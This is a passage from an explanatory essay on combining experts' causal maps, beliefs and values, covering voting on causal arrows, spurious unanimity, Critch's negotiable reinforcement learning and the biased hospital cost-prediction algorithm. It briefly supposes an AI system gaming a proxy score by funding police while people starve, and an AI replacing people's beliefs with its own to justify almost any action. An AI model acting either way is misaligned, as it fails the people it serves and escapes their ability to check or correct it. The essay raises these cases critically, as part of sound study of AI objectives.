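High thresholds can also delete a belief that everyone shares. The agency's original experts all think conflict leads to famine but disagree about how. With three people and four factors, the formula requires unanimity. Neither arrow out of conflict has three votes, so the combined map would leave conflict unconnected to anything. Bradley and colleagues recognise this problem but do not propose a specific solution.

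Another option is to vote on the arrows in a fixed order and reject any arrow that would complete a circle. This gives up independence, because the fate of an arrow now depends on earlier votes. In the circular case, whichever of the three disputed arrows comes last loses, and the result is always one expert's complete map:

| Arrow that comes last | Resulting map | Would preventing conflict reduce famine? |
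|---|---|---|
| Conflict → crops | Expert 1's | No, conflict is a result of famine |
| Crops → famine | Expert 2's | No, nothing on the map causes famine |
| Famine → conflict | Expert 3's | Yes, by protecting crops |

A chair who wanted the agency to pay for peace negotiations could get that result just by putting the arrow from famine to conflict last. Bradley and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation.

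The purpose of a map sometimes suggests an order for considering its arrows. In *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) combine experts' maps to decide which information a machine-learning system may use. They want the system to make the same prediction about a person as it would have made if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different. Their method considers the arrows nearest to the prediction first. The chair therefore has less to decide, though the method still needs a way to break ties, such as alphabetical order.

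One version of their method starts by removing every factor that any expert thinks the protected attribute affects. This is deliberately cautious, but it lets a single expert veto a useful factor and may leave the system with no information. The follow-up, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), adds a step that combines the predictions from the experts' models after the experts have voted on the graph.

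The agency could instead choose the loop-free map that differs from the experts' maps on the fewest arrows in total. The result wouldn't depend on the order of voting, but this method doesn't settle the circular case. Each expert's map differs from each of the other two on two arrows, for a total of four, and no other loop-free map has a lower total. The agency would need a tie-breaker, and would again end up choosing one expert's map.

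The agency could also let one trusted expert draw the map and ask all the experts for the probabilities. This may be acceptable if that expert knows more about the whole system than the others do, but an agency that consults several experts usually wants to use more than one of their maps.

### Averaging probabilities loses shared knowledge

The agency would not avoid these problems by skipping the maps and averaging the experts' probabilities, because the average can contradict a causal judgment that all the experts share.

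Suppose two experts agree that drought and conflict are independent, so that neither makes the other more likely. One is optimistic and gives each a probability of 0.2. The other is pessimistic and gives each 0.8. Because they consider the events independent, they multiply to get the probability of both happening together:

| | Drought | Conflict | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
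| Pessimist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

If drought and conflict were independent in the averaged probabilities, the chance of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it is 0.34. In the averages, a drought therefore raises the probability of conflict from 50% to 0.34/0.5 = 68%, although both experts deny any connection.

For two equally weighted experts, the gap is a quarter of the product of their disagreements about drought and conflict, or ¼ × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It disappears only if they agree on at least one of the two probabilities. Geometric averaging, which multiplies probabilities and takes a root, preserves independence in this example, but Bradley and colleagues cite a 1984 proof by Genest and Wagner that it doesn't always do so.

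Genest and Wagner concluded that preserving independence is not a reasonable demand. Their conclusion makes sense if the agency is only forecasting. An agency that doesn't know which expert to believe should treat a drought as evidence that the pessimist is right, and so expect more conflict. However, the agency can't use that evidence to predict what would happen if it intervened. According to both experts, supplying water would not prevent conflict, but an AI system that chose actions from the averaged probabilities might act as if it would.

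### Agreeing on the map first

Bradley and colleagues recommend that the group first agree on a map by one of the routes above. The experts then estimate the probability of each factor given its direct causes. The agency averages each of these probabilities across the experts and multiplies the averages to get the probability of any combination of events. Suppose the agreed map has no connection between drought and conflict, and the experts' estimates average 0.5 for each. The agency then gets a probability of 0.25 that both happen, as it should if the two are independent, which the experts all believe.

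This lets the agency give the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict, whereas a simple average of complete forecasts gives each expert the same weight on everything. The experts also have easier questions to answer. With four factors that can each be high or low, a complete forecast requires 15 probabilities for combinations such as high rainfall with poor crops, little conflict and severe famine. If the agreed map has arrows from rainfall to crops, from crops to conflict, and from both crops and conflict to famine, each expert gives only 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 probabilities, one for each combination of a factor's direct causes.

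But an expert who lost the vote may not know how to answer. Suppose she thinks that conflict ruins crops but crops have no effect on conflict, and the agency asks how likely conflict is if crops are poor. If she takes the question to be about hearing of a poor harvest, she will think conflict more likely, because conflict may have caused it. If she takes it to be about locusts destroying the harvest, she won't. She could also set her own view aside and answer as if the agreed map were correct. Bradley and colleagues describe these three readings but leave open how an expert would arrive at the third kind of answer. The agency should at least tell the experts which reading it intends.

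Mistakes in the map also carry over into the probabilities. If a high threshold has removed both arrows out of conflict, the agency's famine forecast will be the same in war and in peace, even though all the original experts expect war to make famine more likely. A lower threshold keeps more real effects but again risks creating circles.

### Combining only compatible models

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, avoid forcing every opinion into one map. They merge models that fit together and assign probabilities to the alternatives where they don't. Their models contain an equation for each factor as well as arrows. For a factor C that two models share, model M₁ *dominates* M₂ if it meets three requirements:

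- The direct causes of C in M₂ are also its nearest causes in M₁, counting only factors that both models contain. M₁ may have extra steps in between.
- In M₁, outside influences can reach C only through those causes.
- If someone sets the other shared factors to the same values in both models, C takes the same value in both.

Two models are *fully compatible* if, for each factor they share, one model dominates the other. The dominant model can differ from factor to factor, and the merged model takes each factor's equation from whichever model dominates. For example, suppose one expert says that drought causes famine, and another says that drought ruins crops and ruined crops cause famine. If they predict the same amount of famine for every level of drought, the merged model is the more detailed one.

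Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging compatible models never creates a causal cycle and preserves what each model implies about its own factors. A looser definition of compatibility requires agreement only when the factors that one expert left out have their usual values.

Two of the famine experts have incompatible models. One thinks that conflict affects famine directly, and the other thinks that it does so only through crops, so only the first expects famine to increase if conflict increases while crops stay the same. Alrajeh and colleagues add an expert who agrees about the direct effect and also thinks that government corruption causes conflict. Her model is compatible with the direct-effect model and extends it.

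The agency now assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the expert who believes in the route through crops, 0.6 to the one who believes in the direct effect, and 0.5 to the one who added corruption. For each set of experts, it calculates the probability that those experts and no others are right. It then leaves out the impossible sets and divides each remaining probability by their total, which is 0.56.

| Who is right | Calculation | Probability |
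|---|---|---|
| Only the crops expert | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only the direct-effect expert | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only the corruption expert | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| The direct-effect and corruption experts | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

These probabilities help in choosing what to do. Corruption is a cause of famine in the last two rows, with a combined probability of 54%. Conflict has a direct effect on famine in every row but the first, so there is an 86% probability that guarding food convoys addresses a real cause. Conflict leads to famine, directly or indirectly, in all four rows, which is the shared belief that the unanimity rule deleted.

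The calculation treats the experts' chances of being right as independent. But experts who trained on the same research will often be wrong together, and the method would then give their agreement too much weight. The number of combinations can also grow quickly, and 20 experts whose models are all compatible produce over a million. The results also depend heavily on the confidence numbers, which the agency has to supply.

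Alrajeh and colleagues argue that their method meets all the theorem's conditions except neutrality. When two compatible models contain the same factors, the method keeps an arrow only if both models have it. They don't think neutrality is a reasonable requirement, and they are probably right, since most missing arrows are ones nobody considered. Their claim to accept every input is less convincing, because the merging step rejects incompatible models. The agency then gets a list of maps with probabilities, which is often more useful than a single map but is a different kind of answer from the one the theorem rules out.

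### Disagreement, or different specialities?

Some experts seem to disagree only because they studied different things. Alrajeh and colleagues discuss two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised, one from Pennsylvania and one from Texas. In the Pennsylvania account, disorder comes from corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. In the Texas account, it comes from rapid growth in the number of inmates, the use of inmates to keep order, and deprivation.

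All six factors might matter, but neither account shows what happens when, say, corruption and overcrowding occur together. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore allow a partial merger that lists all six causes and leaves the unknown combinations blank. They also suggest dividing large models into parts, so that experts who disagree about prison disorder can still combine what they know about religious leaders or street clothing.

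Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, ask each expert to record which possible causes they considered. In their example, one chemist studies how temperature affects a reaction, and another studies how it affects the production of an ingredient. Each chemist's map omits the effect the other studied. Under the stricter definition, the two maps contradict each other, but the record shows that neither chemist examined the other's question, so the merged model can include both effects.

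People drawing stakeholder maps could keep a similar record by marking a few important arrows as "considered and rejected".

Friedenberg and Halpern's method can still produce loops. If one model has arrows from A to B and from C to D, and the other has arrows from B to C and from D to A, the merged model has a loop from A to B to C to D and back to A. They recommend laying one graph over the other and checking for loops before merging.

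Most of the newest work combines graphs produced by algorithms. Wu and colleagues give more weight to graphs that predict held-out data well. Where such data exist, this is a sensible replacement for the agency's personal confidence. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) presents a method that consults an imperfect expert about particular arrows. In *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026), a language model scores each algorithm from 0 to 10 on every disputed relation, and the scores determine the weights. The weights can therefore differ by topic, as Bradley and colleagues wanted, but whoever chooses the language model and writes its instructions gains some influence over the result, as a chair does by setting the voting order.

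### Does the theorem apply to stakeholder maps?

One of the theorem's conditions is acyclicity, which means that causal maps can't contain loops, but causal loop diagrams and fuzzy cognitive maps exist partly to show loops. Bradley and colleagues regard giving up acyclicity as a major departure from how most theorists understand causation, though it is normal practice in stakeholder maps. Once loops are allowed, majority voting among an odd number of people meets the other three conditions.

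The agency's circle may even be correct. A poor harvest can cause famine, famine can lead to fighting, and fighting can ruin the next harvest. Each expert may have seen two parts of this circle, in which case combining their maps by majority vote revealed the whole, which none of them knew.

The modeller can also remove the circle by drawing each factor once per time step, as with the town's traffic. The experts then only have to accept that causes come before their effects, without agreeing on whether famine comes before conflict in general. If they do, the time-order solution works with any voting threshold.

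A map divided into time steps omits effects that occur within a single step. If fighting and food prices drive each other up within weeks, a yearly map cannot show either effect. A monthly map can, but for each year it needs 12 copies of each of the agency's four factors, or 48 in total. Participants could still draw each arrow only once if they believe the same effects operate every month.

Participants also need to know whether an arrow means only a direct effect or any effect, direct or indirect. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) shows that a combined graph can lack a property that every original graph had. Suppose one person draws an arrow from drought to crops and another draws one from crops to famine. If arrows include indirect effects, a map with both should also have an arrow from drought to famine, but nobody drew it. Endriss and Grandi prove an extension of Arrow's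 theorem that covers many such properties, so allowing loops does not remove every difficulty. Asking participants to draw only direct effects avoids the problem of the missing arrow, but not the others.

A vote on arrows doesn't settle how strong each effect is, and in a loop, disagreements about strength can make the difference between predicting a bad year and predicting a catastrophe. Suppose everyone accepts the famine circle, but some think that half of a harvest loss comes back as a further loss after one trip around it, while others think that 90% does. If g is the share that comes back, the total loss is 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) times the original one. The total is therefore twice the original loss if g = 0.5 and ten times if g = 0.9. Averaging the shares to 0.7 gives a total of about 3.3 times the original loss, while averaging the two predictions gives 6 times.

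The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same list of factors. Stakeholders often don't, so someone has to decide whether corruption belongs on the map before anyone can vote on the arrows to and from it. Alrajeh and colleagues can merge models with different factors, but they assume that two experts who use the same word mean the same thing. Workshop participants may use "conflict" for anything from a land dispute to a civil war.

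The choice among these methods can determine which proxies for an AI objective look acceptable. Suppose the aid agency wants an AI system to prevent famine and proposes scoring it on the number of violent incidents, which are easier to count than hungry people. On Expert 3's map, less violence leads to better harvests and less famine. On Expert 1's map, violence is only a symptom, and the system could improve its score by paying for more police while people starve. If the agency voted on the arrows in a fixed order, the person who set the order would also decide whether the proxy passed. As with the flounder proxy, the agency should test the score on each map separately and find out whether conflict damages harvests.

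## A duel, and one AI serving people who disagree about facts

The famine experts disagreed about causes, but they all wanted to prevent famine. People who want different things can still agree on a decision if their disagreements about facts and values happen to cancel out. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel, slightly better than not fighting.

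They can't both be right about who will win. If they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would call off the duel:

| Probability that the first man wins | First man expects | Second man expects |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (the first man's belief) | +0.10 | −4.10 |
| 50% | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 15% (the second man's belief) | −4.10 | +0.10 |

A man has to be more than five-sixths sure of winning to want the duel, and no single probability makes both men that sure.

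Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this *spurious unanimity* and gives a political example. Everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour, and an international organisation would pay for it. One group considers the local way of life backward and expects the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The other group treasures that way of life and expects it to survive, because the country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Mongin argues that because the two groups' reasons contradict each other, the organisation should not treat their unanimous wish as a reason to build, though it isn't a reason to refuse either.

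Ana and Ben's votes for the ring road had the same flaw. Causal maps would reveal the problem that a referendum on the bridge would hide, because only one group would draw a strong arrow from the bridge to foreign influence.

Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that, under the standard theory of rational choice, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all, there are infinitely many options they would both prefer for conflicting reasons.

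### Why beliefs and values can't simply be combined separately

A planner might try to avoid the problem by combining everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities and everyone's values into one scale, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. Averaging the duellists' beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning, so the planner expects an average of −2 per man and forbids the duel. But both men wanted to fight, so the planner violates the *Pareto principle*, which requires choosing one option over another if everyone prefers it.

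Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* that this conflict is unavoidable. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to respect the Pareto principle. The only procedures that meet all these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single person, whatever the others believe.

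Suppose a planner is buying equipment for two gardeners, Nora and Omar. A water tank is useful only in a dry summer and a greenhouse only in a wet one. Each gardener just wants something useful and doesn't care what the other gets. Nora thinks a dry summer is 80% likely, so she wants a tank. Nobody objects, so the planner should give her one, which makes sense only if the planner thinks a dry summer is more likely than a wet one. Omar thinks a dry summer is only 30% likely, so he wants a greenhouse. By the same reasoning, the planner should think a wet summer is more likely.

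No single probability can justify both purchases. The planner can avoid the contradiction by ignoring one gardener, which makes the other a dictator.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that the problem can arise for a single group with one fixed set of opinions, as it does for Nora and Omar, even without requiring a general procedure for every possible group. If the planner must follow only preferences that everyone holds strictly, someone becomes a dictator. If the planner must also follow a preference when some people hold it and the rest are indifferent, there is no solution.

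These results assume that people's opinions differ enough. If the gardeners had the same beliefs, the planner could add up their values with fixed weights, as the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955. If they wanted exactly the same outcomes, the planner could average their beliefs. The impossibility arises when people differ in both beliefs and values, as they usually do when deciding what an AI system should aim for.

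### Counting only agreement that rests on shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler solve this by weakening the Pareto principle. They call an option a *lottery* if everyone gives the same probabilities to its possible outcomes, and they require the planner to follow unanimous judgments only when comparing lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be too. The duel isn't a lottery in this sense, so the planner no longer has to go along with the men's agreement to fight.

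This condition holds exactly when the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, and the planner's values are a weighted sum of theirs. The condition is about preferences, but it also determines the planner's beliefs. Suppose everyone thinks that an event is 50% likely. They are then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The planner must be indifferent too, so the planner must also think the event is 50% likely. The proof extends this reasoning to events people disagree about.

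The weights on beliefs must add up to one, but the condition alone doesn't stop some weights from being zero or negative. Further conditions turn the sums into averages in which everyone has a positive weight. Gilboa and colleagues say only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

The repair has a drawback when a choice affects only one person. If the planner averages the gardeners' beliefs, it puts the chance of a dry summer at 55% and gives them both tanks. Nora doesn't care what Omar has in his own garden, but her belief about the weather keeps him from getting the greenhouse he wanted.

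Averaging can also throw away information. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that people may agree on a probability only because each of them knows something the others don't. In an example from Mongin, 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. A planner then asks each person how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even.

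Both draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other did too, so each answers 10%. The average is also 10%, but the right answer is 100%. The planner could work this out, because anyone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%.

Something similar could happen with causal maps. Suppose a farmer knows that fertiliser use has doubled, and an angler knows that the river has warmed. Each might think an algal bloom unlikely, though anyone who knew both facts would expect one. Asking people what they have seen, before pooling their conclusions, would prevent this mistake.

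Pivato and Tchouante have a deeper objection to the 2004 result, which is that one theorem shouldn't settle both which beliefs are right, a question of evidence, and which values are right, a question of ethics. They use two conditions instead. The first applies to events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as where a roulette wheel stops. It implies that the planner should add up people's values, but it doesn't determine the planner's beliefs. The second applies when everyone agrees on which of two outcomes they prefer, and it constrains only the planner's beliefs. Their approach supports consulting people separately about causes and aims, as the school district with the AI tutor could do.

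### A gentler test for agreements

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a test in which a unanimous preference counts if everyone would still prefer the option under some single shared belief. They don't have to actually agree on the probabilities. The duel fails this test, but Omar's greenhouse passes because, if everyone shared his belief, he would choose it and Nora wouldn't mind.

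The paper's example is a start-up that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. The founder thinks success is 90% likely but can't risk her own money. An investor who thinks it is only 30% likely puts up the $1 million in return for half of the profit. His expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. The deal makes sense for both of them at either probability, so it isn't just a bet between them.

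This test doesn't require the shared belief to be plausible, or even held by anybody. The bridge might therefore pass, because if everyone expected only a little extra trade, the people who want to modernise might still welcome the convenience. The bridge would then pass even if a flood of foreign goods were almost certain and half of the country would hate the result. A stricter version, which the paper credits to Gayer, requires each person to still prefer the option under everyone else's beliefs. The start-up passes this version too, but the bridge fails, because the people who treasure the old way of life wouldn't want it if they expected what the modernisers expect.

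Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that spurious unanimity can also arise when people give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, even if everyone accepts the same set of possible probabilities.

### A robot that settles bets

An AI system that acts for several people or groups, its *principals*, faces the planner's problem repeatedly, because it keeps receiving new information and making new decisions. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what plan the principals would choose for it in advance. He looks for a *Pareto-optimal* plan, one that can't be made better for one principal without being made worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs.

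His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both would prefer this plan.

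A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights can't follow this plan. The cake's colour makes no difference to how much anyone enjoys it, so if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever colour it sees. To carry out the plan both prefer, it has to change the weights after seeing the colour.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present the general rule, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, test it in a simulation. If principal j starts with weight wⱼ and gave probability Pⱼ(o) to what the system then observed, given the actions it took, the new weight is

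wⱼ′ = wⱼ Pⱼ(o) / Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(o).

The denominator sums over all the principals, so the new weights add up to one. The system evaluates each action by each principal's own beliefs and values, and combines the results using these weights.

Suppose a fishery agency builds an AI system to set catch limits for harvesters and environmentalists, who start with equal weights. The harvesters give a 0.9 probability to the fish stock rising this year, and the environmentalists give it 0.3. If the stock rises, the harvesters' new weight is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75, and the environmentalists' is 0.25. After two more years with the same predictions and outcome, the harvesters' weight would be 0.96.

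Both groups could rationally have accepted this beforehand, because each gave up influence in a future it thought unlikely in exchange for more in one it expected. The harvesters thought the stock would probably rise, so they cared more about having influence if it did. The environmentalists thought a rise was unlikely, so they preferred to have influence if the stock fell.

When principals have the same beliefs, they make the same predictions, and the weights stay fixed. A planner who averages beliefs and updates by Bayes' rule would use the same formula to give more credence to the better forecaster. Unlike that planner, this system also changes how much each principal's wishes count.

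In Desai and colleagues' simulation, a software agent moved across a grid of icy squares. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work, while the other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would fail. In a world where every move worked, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, so the first principal's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

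Eight successes in a row would happen 17% of the time even if the second principal were right (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), so a principal with correct beliefs can lose influence through bad luck. The other principal's loss shows that someone who calls an event impossible permanently loses all influence if it happens, even if they were right about everything else.

### Would people accept this as fair?

Critch admits that the rule is somewhat counterintuitive, but argues that principals who reject it turn down a plan that each of them considers better. He doesn't claim that being Pareto-optimal makes a plan fair, and he points out that serving one principal and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. A satisfactory agreement would at least have to take into account what each side could get without the other. Critch mainly worries that rival nations might rush to build competing AI systems if they can't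 agree on how to share one, so he wants to make sharing as attractive as possible.

An agreement also has to hold after someone loses the bet. Critch and Russell say such contracts could help negotiations as long as the principals uphold them afterwards. In the simulation, the second principal's expected reward dropped sharply once the agent turned away from goal 2. Desai and colleagues recognise that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

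NeurIPS (2018) accepted the simulation paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, and published its reviews. One reviewer doubted that people would agree to the rule or feel good about it, because people often prefer a fair result to an efficient one. Another hoped the rule would discourage lying, since a principal gains influence by providing a model that predicts events well.

The cake example shows that people can still gain by lying. Suppose Alice tells the robot that red and green are equally likely, while Bob reports his true beliefs. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36, just enough for the robot to split it. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from always splitting the cake. Critch lists honesty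 among the problems his approach has not yet solved.

A more basic objection is that the cake plan is a duel with lower stakes. Both people prefer the bet to an even split only if Alice thinks red is more than two-thirds likely and Bob thinks it is less than one-third likely. No shared belief could satisfy both conditions, so the plan fails the no-betting test. It also produces less in total, since one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while an even split would give each of them 20.

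Two companies that understand the bet and could absorb a loss might reasonably accept such a contract, but it is a poor rule for a public system. How well the environmentalists forecast this year's stock has little bearing on how much weight their wish to protect the fish should have, and a few good years would leave them with almost no say, just when the system might be allowing too much fishing. The rule would also tend to favour principals with more data. Critch's theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own, but people who knew that a company had better data might want to see that data before agreeing.

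A public agency could use the formula to decide whose forecasts to trust while keeping the weights on people's values fixed. Each principal might then expect to gain less than they would from a bet, but nobody would lose influence for predicting badly.

### Whose causal beliefs should an AI use?

One answer is that an AI system should take only goals from people and get its beliefs about causes from evidence or its own model of the world. Gilboa and colleagues point out that tastes can't be wrong, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs must be. If parents want their children to be healthy and believe that a useless supplement will do this, a system that buys the supplement follows their instructions but doesn't give them what they want. Using one well-tested causal model would also remove spurious unanimity, because the system would predict the bridge's likely effects and each group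 could then say whether it wanted them.

A capable AI system may need such a model anyway. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If an AI system's model predicts the effects of its actions better than people do, replacing parts of the model with people's mistaken beliefs will make the system worse at achieving what those people want.

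The opposing view starts from the difficulty of asking people only for their ends. People asked for their ultimate ends tend to give answers such as "health" or "a good life", which are too vague to guide a decision. They often find out what they want by thinking about particular means. The Bridge River stakeholders could judge what extra fish were worth only when they saw the cost of a particular flow. Similarly, someone who asks for a village school may want education, a meeting place and a reason for young families to stay, but may not think of the last two until someone proposes busing the children elsewhere. A system that recorded only "education" might choose busing, which would not serve the other two ends.

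People may also have no way to check the system's model. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail the people it serves if they can't monitor or verify what it does. When such a system rejects a common belief, people can't tell whether it has discovered something or made a mistake. Evidence can also mislead. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, software learns from biased arrest records, and the communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. Those communities may know that the records partly show where the police patrol, a causal belief the software needs.

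Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't remove this worry. The model it guarantees covers only what matters to the agent's own score. A system that allocates sports funding to maximise participation doesn't need to learn how junk food at the clubs affects children's health, and better predictions of participation wouldn't reveal this gap in its model.

Finally, better knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to decide. A doctor may know far more than a patient about what a treatment will do, but still needs the patient's consent. A planner who is sure the summer will be dry can warn Omar and show him the forecast, but isn't thereby entitled to fill his garden with a water tank. An AI system that replaced people's beliefs with its own could justify almost any action as what they would want if they knew better, and they could object only by disputing a model they can't inspect.

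Using evidence is most justified when a belief makes predictions that people can check before much harm is done. If the harvesters and environmentalists disagree about how regulators respond to a growing stock, the agency should check past catch limits rather than average their opinions or accept either group's belief because it is sincere. When a choice mainly affects the person making it, or when nobody outside the company that built the system can test its model, there is the strongest case for using people's own beliefs.

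A group can consent without approving every causal claim, by agreeing in advance on who will make the forecasts, what would count as a failed forecast and which decisions will come back to the group.

Before adopting an objective that everyone supports, developers should show each group the other groups' maps and ask whether it would still support the objective if those maps were right. In Mongin's country, the people who treasure the old way of life would say no. The developers would then know that they need evidence about the bridge's effects, and that at least one group may withdraw its support when it sees that evidence.

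## A hospital risk score and the choice of what to predict

Hospitals in the United States use software to choose which patients get extra help. One widely used program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its makers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the program missed many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

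The help comes from care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital the team studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The team had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and anaemia than White patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

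The software predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The software also didn't use race as an input. A more accurate cost prediction would not have fixed the problem, because the makers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and discrimination. The overall averages don't show this gap because Black patients were sicker, and so cost more on average ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

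### The map behind the mistake

The makers' choice of target implied a map with one arrow, from need to cost. A more complete map has at least three chains:

- **Need:** illness → (+) care received → (+) cost.
- **Access:** barriers to care → (−) care received → (+) cost.
- **Selection:** cost → (+) risk score → (+) place in the programme → (+) care received → (+) cost.

Cost is a poor proxy for illness because it depends on access to care as well as health. Selecting patients by predicted cost also creates a reinforcing loop. Patients who get little care cost little, so they receive low scores and miss a programme that would have given them more care. Nobody has measured how strong this loop is, but a hospital that scores its patients every year could repeat it many times.

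Cost data alone would not have revealed the missing arrow, because a low bill can mean that someone is healthy or that they can't get to a doctor. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal models can produce the same data. They recommend using experiments, expert knowledge and work with the people affected to choose between them.

### What a different target achieved

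Obermeyer's team trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest:

| What the model predicts | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
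| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those scored as highest risk. All the models looked reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy, so a developer comparing them only on those measures would have had little reason to worry about which outcome to predict.

The study's best-known figure is larger. According to the abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to swap were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model predicts perfectly, and never brought in sick White patients from below the cut-off. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new target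 can achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to an index of health and cost but kept the same inputs and training process, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands. Human review did not make up for a bad target, perhaps because the doctors saw one patient at a time and couldn't see the pattern.

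### Would a workshop have prevented it?

Martin and colleagues, who worked at Google, DeepMind and the consultancy System Stars, propose using community-based system dynamics before anyone chooses what to predict. They argue, though nobody has tested this, that Black patients could probably have averted the mistake if they had taken an equal part in defining the problem.

A workshop could plausibly have caught the problem with using cost to measure need, since people who have struggled to get an appointment know that low spending doesn't mean good health. But researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care for the same needs, so the makers could have learned this from existing research. A workshop would have helped only if someone had told the participants that the software would use cost to measure need. The makers also had a reason to prefer cost, because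 the programme was partly meant to save money.

In a fair test, several product teams would get the same problem before choosing what to predict. Half would hold a mapping workshop with patients, and the other half would spend the same time with a health researcher and a checklist of common causes of bias. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used could then count how many teams noticed that access to care affects cost.

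Martin and colleagues also describe how a company could fit such workshops into its work. Product managers and researchers would hold them when they first discuss an idea, and the resulting map would become part of the document that specifies what engineers should build.

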